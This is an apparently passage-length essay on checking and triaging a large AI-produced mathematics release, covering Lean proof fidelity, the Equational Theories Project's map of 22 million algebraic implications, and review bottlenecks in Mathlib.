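### Comparing the statements with the claims

People still have to check the fidelity of the 300 or so certified results, meaning whether the formal statements match the original propositions. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this. By November some people had started checking. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (Cârstea and Oksanen, 2026) lists MathVet, a project in which Tejpal Virk reviews the fidelity of the statements, and a volunteer group that revises manuscripts and reruns comparator on the Lean proofs. Cârstea and Oksanen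 do not say what MathVet found, and rerunning comparator does not test fidelity.

They also mention a Lean argument that relates OpenAI's formal version of the exponential time hypothesis to Anthropic's. The hypothesis is a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. A second version from a different company can expose a mistake in the first, though it does not end the regress that Kallel and El Louadi described.

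Cârstea and Oksanen's own subject, the Calderón problem, shows why somebody has to compare the Lean proofs with the manuscripts' claims. The problem is whether electrical measurements on the surface of a body determine how its interior conducts. In the anisotropic version, the conductivity depends on direction, and the interior can at best be determined up to a distortion that leaves the measured surface in place, because such a distortion does not change the measurements. The main claim of one OpenAI manuscript is that this is possible for smooth materials in three or more dimensions, even with measurements on only a patch of the surface. The manuscript's group includes a Lean proof, but of a different theorem, in which measurements fail to determine conductivities that are not smooth. A reader who knew only that the group had a Lean proof could easily conclude that Lean's kernel had checked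 the main claim.

Cârstea and Oksanen set out to certify a special case, in which the body is the unit ball B in three dimensions, measurements are available on its whole surface, and the material is uniform outside it. They describe the material by a metric g, a smoothly varying 3 × 3 matrix. On 8 October they fixed the formal statement in a public file, before they began generating a proof. To keep it short, they did not define the usual map from voltages to currents. Instead, for each smooth function f, they take the smallest possible energy

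E_g(f) = inf ∫_B ∇uᵀ g⁻¹ ∇u √(det g) dx,

where u ranges over the smooth functions that equal f outside the ball. These energies carry the same information as the boundary measurements.

The theorem assumes that two metrics g₁ and g₂ give the same energy for every f. It concludes that there is a smooth map Φ with a smooth inverse that fixes every point outside the ball and turns one metric into the other:

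g₂(x) = DΦ(x)ᵀ g₁(Φ(x)) DΦ(x),

where DΦ is the matrix of partial derivatives of Φ. An auditor has to check three main definitions, for the permitted metrics, the smallest energy and the transformation rule.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex did most of the work on the proof, with some help from Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents started from OpenAI's manuscript but were free to depart from its argument. The kernel accepted the proof, which certifies the special case as stated by two mathematicians who chose the statement and can explain it. The general theorem still has no such certificate. As with Bloom's benchmark, people settled the statement before machines worked on the proof.

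### How readers looked for what mattered

OpenAI's guide to the release ran to about 40 pages and summarized the results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told The Verge that just going through the summaries was overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his specialty in number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports, citing New Scientist. He had to look at all 30 to find the seven, which is the work triage is meant to save.

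Other guides appeared within days. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, covers 103 groups and 188 manuscripts in computer science, combinatorics, logic and neighbouring subjects. It sorts them by field and marks each group that has a Lean proof. Specialists can quickly find their own subject, but the list doesn't rank the results. It gives one line each to a technical bound for two-way automata and a proof, on a famous problem, that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. The Lean mark also applies to a whole group, so it can mislead in the same way as the Calderón group.

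On 8 October the number theorist Frank Calegari posted a short digest of some of the results on his blog, selected by his own judgement. His judgement is probably the best filter available for results in his area, but it doesn't help readers sort results in fluid dynamics. An expert compiling such a digest can also miss an important result if the manuscript is too badly written.

The website Proofs and Prompts published a collection called "100 reactions to 100 solutions" on the same day. Which manuscripts it highlights depends on whom the editor asked or found and what those people chose to comment on. Two days after a release, people mostly comment on problems they already know. A lemma gets no reaction at that stage, whether it will matter in five years or never. Social media also favours famous problems, as well as people with many followers. News of errors travelled fastest there, so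 a mathematician who did not follow the right accounts could spend days on a manuscript that others already knew to be wrong.

Leech and colleagues made a broader survey. For each result they selected, they considered its significance, originality and any practical use, whether it had a Lean proof, and whether it had led to further work. These criteria nearly separate validity, fidelity and significance. They judged at least three results to be at the level of a Fields medal. But they wrote the survey in four days and took many of their judgements from specialists' posts, so it can also miss a result that no specialist had noticed.

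Proof Atlas instead used a list of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs of 90 of these in the release. A list like this covers every field and takes no expert's time. However, if each of the 90 belongs to a separate group, the other 282 groups, about three-quarters, get no rank. The list can rank only answers to questions that people had already posed, not new techniques or unexpected connections. The AI systems' ranking probably also reflects how much people have written about a problem, which is a better guide to its fame than to what others could build on the answer.

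### A zero-free strip for the Riemann zeta function

One of the most praised results concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, it is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and a standard extension defines it for every s except 1. The points where it equals zero determine how irregularly the primes are spaced. Apart from a well-understood family, these zeros all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's middle line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that narrows as one moves up the strip.

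A 199-page OpenAI manuscript claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zeros in the strip are symmetric about its middle line, so there would be none below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip would be empty. The number of primes below x would then differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). The claim also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It would therefore rule out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that number theorists have had to allow for in many theorems.

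Liu (2026) explains the method in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. It calculates one average in two ways. The average is built from coefficients of the cubic theta function and depends on a parameter Z that tends to infinity. A direct estimate bounds it by about Z^(3/16). The second calculation contains the reciprocal 1/L of an L-function, which tends to infinity near any zero of L. A zero with real part β would contribute a term of size about Z^(β − 11/16). If β were greater than 7/8, this term would be larger than Z^(3/16), because 7/8 − 11/16 = 3/16, and the two calculations would contradict each other. The difficult part is showing that the remaining terms in the second calculation are too small to cancel this one, which requires first proving the weaker bound of 11/12.

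The evidence for validity is strong. The theorem has a Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues report that an outside repository replicates the check. Cârstea and Oksanen add that Kontorovich wrote a direct Lean proof of the 11/12 bound for the zeta function and that the user LUOLINGc325 independently formalized the 11/12 argument. Even if the proof of 7/8 had a fault, the most surprising part, that some fixed strip contains no zeros, would have separate support. However, all these proofs depend on Lean, so they do not protect against a bug in its kernel.

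Fidelity is unusually easy to judge here. OpenAI's formal statement is nine lines long and uses `riemannZeta`, Mathlib's own definition. For the zeta function alone, one could write the claim like this:

```
theorem zero_free (s : ℂ) (h : (7/8 : ℝ) < s.re) (h1 : s ≠ 1) :
    riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

The first condition is that the real part of s exceeds 7/8, and the second excludes the point where the zeta function has no value. The symbol ℝ makes Lean treat 7/8 as a real number. In whole-number arithmetic, Lean would round 7/8 down to 0, and the statement would falsely claim that the strip contains no zeros. An auditor has little else to check. According to Liu, the certificate covers the bounds for the zeta function and two families of L-functions, but not the applications later in the manuscript.

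Experts quickly agreed that the result was significant. Kontorovich wrote on X that for a human author it would be "an instant Fields Medal", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. Calegari called it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Opinions of its originality were more modest. The manuscript introduces a new sieve, but its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison work together. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the result, because the algorithms it makes deterministic already have fast randomized versions.

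The first follow-up came four days after the release. In the original proof, the bound depends on a length parameter ℓ through the formula 11/12 − ℓ/4, and OpenAI's choice of ℓ = 1/6 gives 7/8, or 0.875. Liu adjusted this and other parameters to lower the bound to about 0.874957, and proved that no choice of parameters can do better within the same system of estimates. The gain is tiny, but knowing the method's limit is useful to anyone who wants to lower the bound further. Liu also digests the original argument in a summary of about 30 pages. He used GPT-6.1 Sol to draft, check references and search for better bounds, and Claude to audit, so the speed does not show how quickly an unaided reader could have understood the proof.

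Others have used the theorem itself. Cârstea and Oksanen cite a further generalization by Dean Cureton and Jesse Thorner, with the company Axiom Math, that gives a zero-free region for Dedekind zeta functions. Peter Murphy used OpenAI's formalized bound in Lean proofs about class numbers, which measure how far certain number systems are from having unique factorization.

The zeta result is not typical of the release. OpenAI did not obtain it by its standard procedure, and people edited the manuscript for readability, according to Free Press Journal. Most of the other manuscripts did not get this editing.

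### What stopped readers

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a more common experience in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A senior colleague found that one of his favourite problems was among those solved and tried to read the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers who spoke to The Verge found explanations that made no sense and results that others had already published.

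Lee's colleague did not need help with triage, because he already knew that the problem mattered, at least to him. He could not follow the exposition. Other well-known problems in the release did not need triage either, since mathematicians had settled their importance long before. The release did not put referees in the position that Joyal forecast. They have to check the mathematics in the 420 or so manuscripts without a Lean proof, working from prose that some experts cannot follow. For the other 300, they have to compare the formal statement with the claim.

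Significance was a bottleneck for a different part of the release, the many groups that answer questions only a few specialists know. Buzzard's seven out of 30 suggests that even a reader in the right field will not want most of the results. A program could not discard these results by looking for trivial steps, because they are not padding like "T and 7 = 7". Whether anyone needs them depends on what specialists in the field are working on.

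Some of the difficulty in reading the manuscripts was avoidable. OpenAI has more or less conceded that the citations, exposition and presentation needed work by promising to improve them in future releases. It could also have released the manuscripts in batches, starting with the certified ones, as Townsend proposed. The Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of more than 700 files at once a display of power, not of scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao shared the association's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

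Those who welcomed the release were mostly talking about its content, so they do not directly contradict these critics. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics and surpassed even the Navier–Stokes solution. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, even found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. There is also a good argument for early publication, whatever one thinks of OpenAI. If a company knows that a conjecture is false and waits a year to improve the prose, others may spend that year trying to prove it.

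The harm to people already working on a problem is a harder objection to answer. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, one of the two mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes dispute, told Business Insider that the October release had wiped out the entire research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. Some also feared that they had unwittingly contributed to the results by using AI tools. Tao had warned in September that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mathematicians may respond by no longer sharing promising ideas. That would also make triage harder, because what others have said they are trying to do is often the best guide to whether a new result matters.

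### Later work

By November, people had reproduced, extended or used parts of the release in several fields. The best record is Cârstea and Oksanen's list, although it covers almost only work in Lean. Joris Roos wrote a Lean proof of an estimate for the trilinear Hilbert transform, a tool of harmonic analysis, from an outline based on OpenAI's argument. Juan Manfredi formalized the main theorem of a manuscript on infinity-harmonic functions. Both claims had rested on machine-written prose until these outsiders' work certified them.

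Other work goes beyond what OpenAI proved. The model had shown that two n × n matrices of complex numbers can be multiplied in roughly n^(9/4) steps. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended the bound to every field, meaning any number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Jacob Sussman improved a bound on the speed of the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies.

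Harald Schilly found parts of a machine-written formal proof reusable, contrary to what Bessis expected. He took lemmas from OpenAI's formal proof of Falconer's conjecture, which concerns how many different distances occur in a set of points, and used them to prove another theorem in Lean. Murphy used the zero-free bound in work on class numbers without repeating any of the 199-page argument, so a certified theorem can be useful before many people have understood it.

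These projects concern about ten of the 372 groups. This undercounts the groups that had found readers, because a specialist can study a manuscript and learn from it without publishing any code. Most of the follow-up work is in preprints and code repositories, and AI tools helped produce some of it in several cases, so someone has to read and audit that work too.

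## The Equational Theories Project: 22 million verified statements summarized as a map

Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project on 25 September 2024 to settle 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions in algebra. More than fifty volunteers contributed, and they had all the answers by 14 April 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The project's collection of results is some 30,000 times as large as OpenAI's, but it didn't overwhelm anyone. Nobody has read every answer or needs to, because anyone can look one up on a map.

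### When one law implies another

A magma is a set with one binary operation, a rule that combines any two elements x and y into an element x ◇ y of the same set. The rule need not have any other property. The integers form one magma under addition and another under subtraction. An equational law is an equation that has to hold for every choice of elements. For example, addition satisfies the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x, but subtraction does not.

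One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The commutative law implies x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (y ◇ z) ◇ x, because y ◇ z is an element and can change places with x. A single magma that satisfies the first law but not the second refutes an implication. For example, x = x ◇ y does not imply x = y ◇ x. If x ◇ y always equals x on the set {0, 1}, the first law holds, but the second fails because it would require 1 ◇ 0 to be 0, and it is 1.

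The project covered every law that uses the operation at most four times. Laws that differ only in the names of the variables, or in which side comes first, count as one. There are 2 such laws with no operation, 5 with one, 39 with two, 364 with three and 4,284 with four, for a total of 4,694. Each law might imply any of the other 4,693, so there are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications.

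*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a question on MathOverflow about whether any law lies between two well-known ones. No algorithm can settle every such question for laws of arbitrary length, so nobody could promise at the outset that the project would finish.

### From 600,000 proofs to 22 million answers

If one law implies another, a finite chain of substitutions always leads from one side of the second law to the other, so a program can search for it. Simple substitutions gave about 15,000 implications. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and applying this rule repeatedly added about four million more. Automated theorem provers, search programs much older than language models, found the rest. One of them, Prover9, takes at most a second to prove everything that follows from any given law on the list, with four exceptions.

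To refute the false implications, contributors started with small magmas. A magma with n elements is a multiplication table with n² entries, and there are about 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements. Testing them all took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these tables refute 13,632,566 implications, 98 percent of the false ones. One table can refute many implications at once. If it satisfies 1,000 of the laws and violates the other 3,694, for example, it refutes 1,000 × 3,694 = 3,694,000 implications.

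There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements, too many to test, so contributors looked for magmas given by a formula. For example, the law x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ x. To show this, take the numbers from 0 to 10 and let x ◇ y be the remainder when x + 7y is divided by 11. The right side of the first law then works out to 56x + 22y, which leaves the same remainder as x, so the law holds. But 1 ◇ 1 is 8, so x = x ◇ x fails. The search of small tables could not have found a counterexample, because the smallest magma with more than one element that satisfies the first law has seven elements.

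At least 820 of the false implications have no finite counterexample. For many of these, contributors built an infinite magma using a method they call greedy. They began with a few table entries that violated the second law, then filled in the missing entries one by one, adding new elements as needed. It takes skill to find rules that keep the first law from requiring two different values for the same entry. People checking such rules by hand often missed cases, which the provers and Lean exposed.

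Two shortcuts reduced the number of refutations needed. First, if equation A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C. Second, reversing the order of every product in an implication gives another implication that is true exactly when the original is. For example, x = x ◇ y does not imply x = y ◇ x, so x = y ◇ x does not imply x = x ◇ y.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications between different laws | 8,173,585 | 13,855,357 | 22,028,942 |
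| Answers with their own proof in Lean | 10,657 | 586,925 | 597,582 |

(Bolan and colleagues give 8,178,279 true implications, which includes the 4,694 cases of a law implying itself.)

Lean's kernel has checked 600,000 of the 22 million answers, or 2.7 percent, many of them in bundles that list everything a single magma refutes. Ordinary programs outside Lean derived the rest from these, because compiling 22 million separate theorems would take too long. Bolan and colleagues note that the whole map could in principle be proved as a single theorem in Lean, but they have not done this. The rules of derivation are simple enough that a serious error is unlikely, but most of the map still depends on those outside programs as well as on Lean.

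### One audit for every statement

In Lean, the first example above looks like this:

```
theorem Equation43_implies_Equation4531 (G : Type*) [Magma G]
    (h : Equation43 G) : Equation4531 G :=
  fun x y z => h x (y ◇ z)
```

The other implications have the same form with different numbers. An auditor has to check the definition of a magma, what it means to satisfy a law, and the list of 4,694 laws, and can then trust the meaning of every statement. The project wrote its own definition of a magma instead of using the corresponding one in Mathlib, but that single short definition covers all 22 million questions. By comparison, OpenAI's August release needed 218 local definitions for ten results.

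Outside Lean, a formal statement could still differ from what its author meant. If a variable has no explicit "for all", Prover9 applies one to the whole formula, even if the author meant it to cover only one side. Several times, contributors who overlooked this obtained apparent proofs of an implication that was still open in December 2025. It was the last open case in a companion project that considers only finite magmas.

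### How people read the answers

A plain list of the answers fills 1.5 gigabytes, most of it repetition. The laws fall into 1,415 groups whose members all imply each other, and the largest group consists of 1,496 laws equivalent to x = y. Only a magma with a single element satisfies x = y, and such a magma satisfies every law, so each of these 1,496 laws implies every other law in the project. That gives 7,020,728 implications, 86 percent of all the true ones. The map shows the whole group as a single point instead of listing millions of correct but nearly worthless theorems.

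The project built four web tools for readers:

- A dashboard counts the implications that contributors have proved, conjectured or not yet settled.
- Equation Explorer shows what a chosen law implies, what implies it and which laws are equivalent to it, with a commentary on some laws.
- Graphiti draws parts of the map as a diagram, with each group of equivalent laws as one point.
- Finite Magma Explorer takes a multiplication table and lists the laws it satisfies. If the table settles an open question, the site tells the user how to submit it.

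All four take their data directly from the Lean proofs, so nobody has to update them by hand. Graphiti can also draw the entire map, but it is too large to navigate comfortably. In practice, people ask about one law or one neighbourhood at a time.

Readers can also treat the answers as a data set and look for patterns that no single implication reveals. The longest chain of implications between inequivalent laws, for instance, has length 15. Bolan and colleagues trained a small neural network on one pair in a thousand, with only the text of the two laws as input, and it predicted the answers for nearly all the other pairs with 92 percent accuracy. Always guessing "false" would be right 63 percent of the time. With 60 percent of the pairs for training, accuracy rose to 99.7 percent. Over the whole map, that still means about 66,000 wrong answers, so the network can't replace proofs. It may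 be most useful for choosing which answer provers should try first when someone extends the map to longer laws.

In *The Latent Space of Equational Theories*, Berlioz and Melliès (2026) mapped the same material differently. They positioned each law by how it behaves on a large sample of finite magmas, and report that chains of implications run through the resulting space in orderly directions. Others use the questions of which laws imply which to test software. *Rózsa* (2026), which deals with certified reasoning about equations, cites an experiment with the prover Vampire, whose latest version can prove all the true implications.

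A convenient summary doesn't prevent misunderstandings. *Less Is More* (2026), a paper on language models' mathematical reasoning, describes the false implications as ones that a search of finite magmas can settle, but 820 of them fail only in infinite magmas. Equation Explorer would have shown the error, because it has separate maps for finite magmas and for magmas in general.

### The two dozen that people wrote up

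About two dozen false implications each needed their own construction. The hardest was the implication from x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) to x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). Contributors took several months to find and formalize a counterexample, and the proof has just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

The contributors who worked on the hard cases in effect decided which results deserved a write-up, and they wrote up what the existing methods could not settle. Bolan and colleagues describe no formal procedure for this choice. Organizers posted tasks, often after a discussion on Lean's chat forum, and volunteers claimed them. Formalizing a delicate construction first required an outline in ordinary language, so the write-up was part of getting the proof into Lean. These outlines are in a shared document called the blueprint, which also lists the hard implications. The project's paper explains the techniques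 that others might reuse.

With this triage, nobody had to read 22 million statements to find the interesting ones. While studying one law, contributors also noticed that every finite magma they found that satisfied it had either n² or 2n² elements for some whole number n. They have no proof that this always holds. Answering a fixed list of yes-or-no questions thus led mathematicians to a new question, contrary to Rav's fear that easy answers would leave them with nothing to ask.

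But an implication that is hard to settle with the available tools is not necessarily significant, and which implications seem hard depends on the order in which people use the tools. Bolan and colleagues suspect that by using automated provers early they missed some implications with more interesting, human-readable proofs. For one law, however, they refuted implications by developing a theory of when two expressions must be equal, similar to the unique factorization of whole numbers into primes. Finite counterexamples later made the theory unnecessary for that purpose, and if somebody had found them first, nobody would have developed it.

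### Would a map work for unrelated theorems?

Some of the reasons the project succeeded would also apply to a collection of unrelated research theorems. People could still work on separate results without coordinating, and Lean could still check contributions from strangers. Language models would now do more of the work than in 2024 and 2025, when contributors found them of little help with the hard cases. But these advantages apply to producing and checking proofs, not to reading them.

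The single audit would not carry over to research theorems, because each brings its own definitions, and understanding one does little to help a reader judge whether the next is faithful. Even the Erdős problems, which were also listed in advance, took experts a lot of time because each had its own ambiguities.

The map is even harder to transfer. In the project, the points on the map are laws and the theorems are the connections between them. If the theorems were the points and implications connected them, the map would collapse into one point, because all proved theorems imply each other. Somebody would have to choose other points, such as standard hypotheses or classes of objects, and chart which theorems connect them. This could work within a narrow field where many results have the same form. The bounds in explicit number theory that Tao wants to update like a spreadsheet are a good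 candidate. But a theorem about fluids and one about error-correcting codes would have no obvious place on the same map.

Fixing the questions in advance also removed the need to judge each answer's significance. Few people care whether law 1,437 implies law 4,269, but the map would be incomplete without the answer. The results of the Busy Beaver Challenge, which Bolan and colleagues compare with their own project, can be summarized even more briefly, as a single number. Its participants analysed about 180 million simple computer programs to find the most steps that any program of a certain size can run before it stops. Most readers need only the answer, which is 47,176,870. In a collection of unrelated theorems, a minor theorem doesn't complete a larger result, so each one has to be worth reading for its own sake.

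Even questions that all have the same form may become unmanageable. Allowing a fifth operation would add 57,882 laws and multiply the number of possible implications by 178, to about 3.9 billion. A computer could easily store and display the answers. But if the hard cases grew in the same proportion, there would be more than 4,000 of them, and somebody would have to find, write up and explain a construction for each.

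## Formal libraries and the risk of clogging them with trivial lemmas

The Equational Theories Project could accept every correct answer because each one settled a question on a fixed list. Mathlib has no such list, so its maintainers decide case by case which correct lemmas belong in it. Machines can now write correct lemmas much faster than anyone can consider them.

### How Mathlib decides what to admit

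Anyone can propose a change to Mathlib by opening a pull request, a set of edits that other people can inspect and discuss. Automated tests rebuild the library with the edits and fail if a proof does not compile or contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Passing these tests establishes that the proofs are valid, but the Lean community describes the absence of sorrys as "a starting point, not an end point" in *Mathlib's values*.

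Reviewers look hardest at definitions, because Lean cannot check that a definition captures the intended concept. They also ask for theorems with the weakest reasonable hypotheses and the strongest conclusions. If a theorem holds without assuming that a space is compact, Mathlib should have that version, so that users don't have to prove compactness before applying it. Definitions should be general too. For example, Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, because a vector space is a special case of a module. According to the Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide*, newcomers regularly ask whether vector spaces are really missing.

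People who don't recognize the general version of a result easily write a duplicate. To catch duplicates, a reviewer can paste the proposed statement into a file and run `exact?`, a command that searches the library for a result that proves it. Reviewers also check names. A contributor might call a lemma `inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1`, but under Mathlib's conventions it is `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`, which someone who knows the conventions has a chance of guessing.

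When maintainers merge code, they agree to keep it working indefinitely as Lean and the rest of the library change, so the Lean community sees no reason to take on results that nobody will ever use. This is a modest judgement of significance, since a lemma should be useful and general but doesn't have to be new or deep. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* adds that the subject should be one that mathematics departments teach or study and that interests the maintainers.

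### Few maintainers and a long queue

Anyone may comment on a pull request, but Rothgang counts 32 reviewers who can recommend a merge and 28 maintainers who can carry it out. Their number has grown much more slowly than the library.

| | 2019 | Latest count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 140,000 | 1.9 million (August 2025) | 14 times |
| Contributors to date | 73 | 770 (August 2026) | 11 times |
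| Maintainers | 11 | 28 (August 2026) | 2.5 times |

The early figures come from *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), whose line count excludes blank lines and comments, so the code has probably grown a little less than the table shows. The latest line count comes from *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025). The contributor count includes everyone who has ever contributed, so it exaggerates the growth in active contributors. In a 2021 discussion called *mathlib growth*, Commelin observed that this total was rising while the number of lines added each month was not. He suggested that one explanation was that an old contributor stopped for every new one who started.

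Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open pull requests, and the Lean community counted just under 2,000 in September 2025. Some of these were waiting for their authors or for other requests, not for a reviewer. But reviews were slow even before the recent growth in AI-written code. In *mathlib PR etiquette*, Ilin (2024) asked how to get two requests reviewed after they had waited a week, and another user told him that weeks or months were normal. On 14 March 2026, the requests at the top of the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* (2026) had been in review for 25 to 100 days. That list puts the requests with the longest inactivity first, so the typical wait was probably shorter.

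A definition can pass review and still be wrong, and corrections wait in the same queue as additions. One request in March concerned the small Schröder numbers, a sequence from combinatorics. Its author reported that Mathlib's version began 1, 1, 1, 3, which did not match the standard sequence. The correction had been in review for 62 days.

Mathlib allows AI-written code, but contributors must disclose which tools they used and how, understand everything they submit, and vouch for it. Rothgang adds that they must not use AI to write comments on pull requests or on the community's chat forum, and that a label marks pull requests written by language models. As of March 2026, the Lean community judged that AI-written code missed Mathlib's standards "by a large margin".

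Many reviewers refuse to review anything without a human author. Most contributors learned to write good Lean from reviews, and the Lean community remarks that for newcomers the lesson is often worth more than the code. Reviewing a pull request that a machine wrote and its sender does not understand takes just as long but teaches nobody. Rothgang warns that such requests, even well-meant ones, risk burning out reviewers. But experienced developers also use AI tools. The March queue included an 88-line proof about Hopf algebras that Kim Morrison, who has worked on Mathlib for years, had prepared with Claude Code.

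### Three large proofs outside Mathlib

Companies have meanwhile produced more formal proof than this process can handle. Rothgang advises contributors to aim for pull requests of 100 to 200 lines in the medium term. The three best-known company developments would need tens of thousands of 200-line requests in total.

| Formal proof | Lines of Lean | Size relative to Mathlib in August 2025 | Pull requests of 200 lines |
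|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | about 200,000 | 11% | 1,000 |
| Unit-distance counterexample | 1.2 million | 63% | 6,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | almost 7 times | 65,000 |

Math, Inc.'s agent Gauss completed the sphere-packing proofs in February 2026, in what The Stanford Daily describes as a collaboration with mathematicians. The code as a whole appears to have stayed outside Mathlib. Mathlib has a label for pull requests that bring in material from the sphere-packing project, so individual lemmas can get in once someone has rewritten them and taken responsibility for them. It is unclear how much of Gauss's own code has entered this way. The main obstacle is the lack of reusable definitions and lemmas, which Bessis described.

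The unit-distance counterexample has an 18-page prose proof and a Lean proof of 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to a deep result missing from the library, which the prose proof could cite but the Lean proof had to derive from first principles. An earlier Lean version that assumed two known theorems had only 14,831 lines, about one percent as many. Different people wrote the two Lean versions, so the comparison is rough, but nearly all of the longer one is probably background.

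Background results should be the most valuable additions to a library, because other theorems need them too. But a machine with one target can prove them in whatever special form that target requires, whereas Mathlib needs general theorems, with definitions that suit its other uses. Generalizing the special version may take as much thought as starting again. The proof is also too large to have been merged into Mathlib in full, and Epoch AI does not mention that any part was merged.

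Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem would be even harder to add to Mathlib, because its 13 million lines would make the library eight times as large. Few mathematicians doubted the theorem, so the formalization's greatest value to a library would again be in reusable background. Kevin Buzzard leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, and one seven-line request from that project in the March queue had been in review for 33 days. Judging by its name, `Countable.of_module_finite`, it concerns the fact that a finitely generated module over a countable ring is countable. At that level of scrutiny, nobody could review Anthropic's proof in full, and Mathlib would not want most of it.

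Human teams also keep large proofs in their own repositories and contribute to Mathlib only the parts that others might need. The Carleson project, for example, had 28 contributors and 35,000 to 40,000 lines. Rothgang considers many of its basics in harmonic analysis suitable for Mathlib. But a separate repository needs upkeep, because Mathlib changes constantly and code written for one version may not compile with the next. Baanen and colleagues warn that if keeping up is too hard, it may become impossible to contribute a project's results back. An abandoned proof can still be checked with the old versions of Lean and Mathlib, but it is hard to combine with newer work.

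### One lemma, many versions

A small example shows why Mathlib is strict about generality. Lean reads `a * b * c * d` as ((a·b)·c)·d, and `mul_assoc` is the rule that (x·y)·z equals x·(y·z). Applying the rule twice moves all the brackets to the right. One could state this for natural numbers, for groups, or for semigroups, which are sets with any associative multiplication:

```
theorem assoc_nat (a b c d : ℕ) :
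    a * b * c * d = a * (b * (c * d)) := by
  rw [mul_assoc, mul_assoc]

theorem assoc_group {G : Type*} [Group G] (a b c d : G) :
    a * b * c * d = a * (b * (c * d)) := by
  rw [mul_assoc, mul_assoc]

theorem assoc_semigroup {S : Type*} [Semigroup S] (a b c d : S) :
    a * b * c * d = a * (b * (c * d)) := by
  rw [mul_assoc, mul_assoc]
```

All three are valid and faithful, but the last makes the others unnecessary, because natural numbers and groups are both semigroups under multiplication. Someone who didn't know this could add more versions for integers, fractions, real numbers, complex numbers and square matrices. A search would then return eight results when one is enough. If a maintainer changed `mul_assoc`, eight proofs might need repairs.

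Even the semigroup version may not deserve a name, since it is only `mul_assoc` used twice. There are 4,862 ways to bracket a product of ten factors, and therefore 11,817,091 equations between two different bracketings. All of them hold in every semigroup, so none is a needless special case like the one for natural numbers. But `simp only [mul_assoc]` proves any of them, so a library can include that one lemma instead of a separate theorem for each equation.

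### The argument that libraries will clog

The argument has four premises:

1. A certified lemma costs almost nothing to produce.
2. Contributors gain by adding lemmas. They rarely get comparable credit for removing one or for merging two into a more general result.
3. Duplicates and needless special cases make a library harder to search, name consistently and maintain.
4. The number of reviewers grows slowly, because it takes months or years to learn to review well.

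If all four hold, either trivial lemmas will fill the library or reviewers will spend more and more time keeping them out. Suppose a program submits 10,000 correct lemmas and a reviewer needs five minutes to reject each one. Rejecting them all would take 833 hours, or about 14 hours for each of Mathlib's 60 reviewers and maintainers, without adding anything to the library.

A lemma that merely compiles takes little effort to produce, but one that meets Mathlib's standards still takes a skilled person's time. This protects the library from being clogged, although reviewers still have to look at each submission to find out whether it meets the standards.

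Some evidence suggests that contributors benefit from adding material. At the University of Washington, Math AI Lab (2026) has students use AI assistants to formalize large parts of undergraduate textbooks. The goal of a project is a publication or a significant open-source contribution, for example to Mathlib. Ilin, who asked in 2024 about the slow reviews of his contributions, leads the textbook project. Its topics include differential geometry and numerical analysis, which Mathlib covers poorly, so this work may be very useful. Even so, one group with good tools can produce more review requests than before, while the number of reviewers stays the same.

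Van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis (2020) point out in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* that logical coherence is only one of the properties a library should have, and that the experts who maintain large libraries spend a lot of time on them. Even renaming a lemma creates work, because maintainers keep the old name for several months, with a warning that directs users to the new one, so that other projects have time to adapt. They would have to do the same for every duplicate lemma that somebody outside the library had started to use.

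### Measurements of reuse

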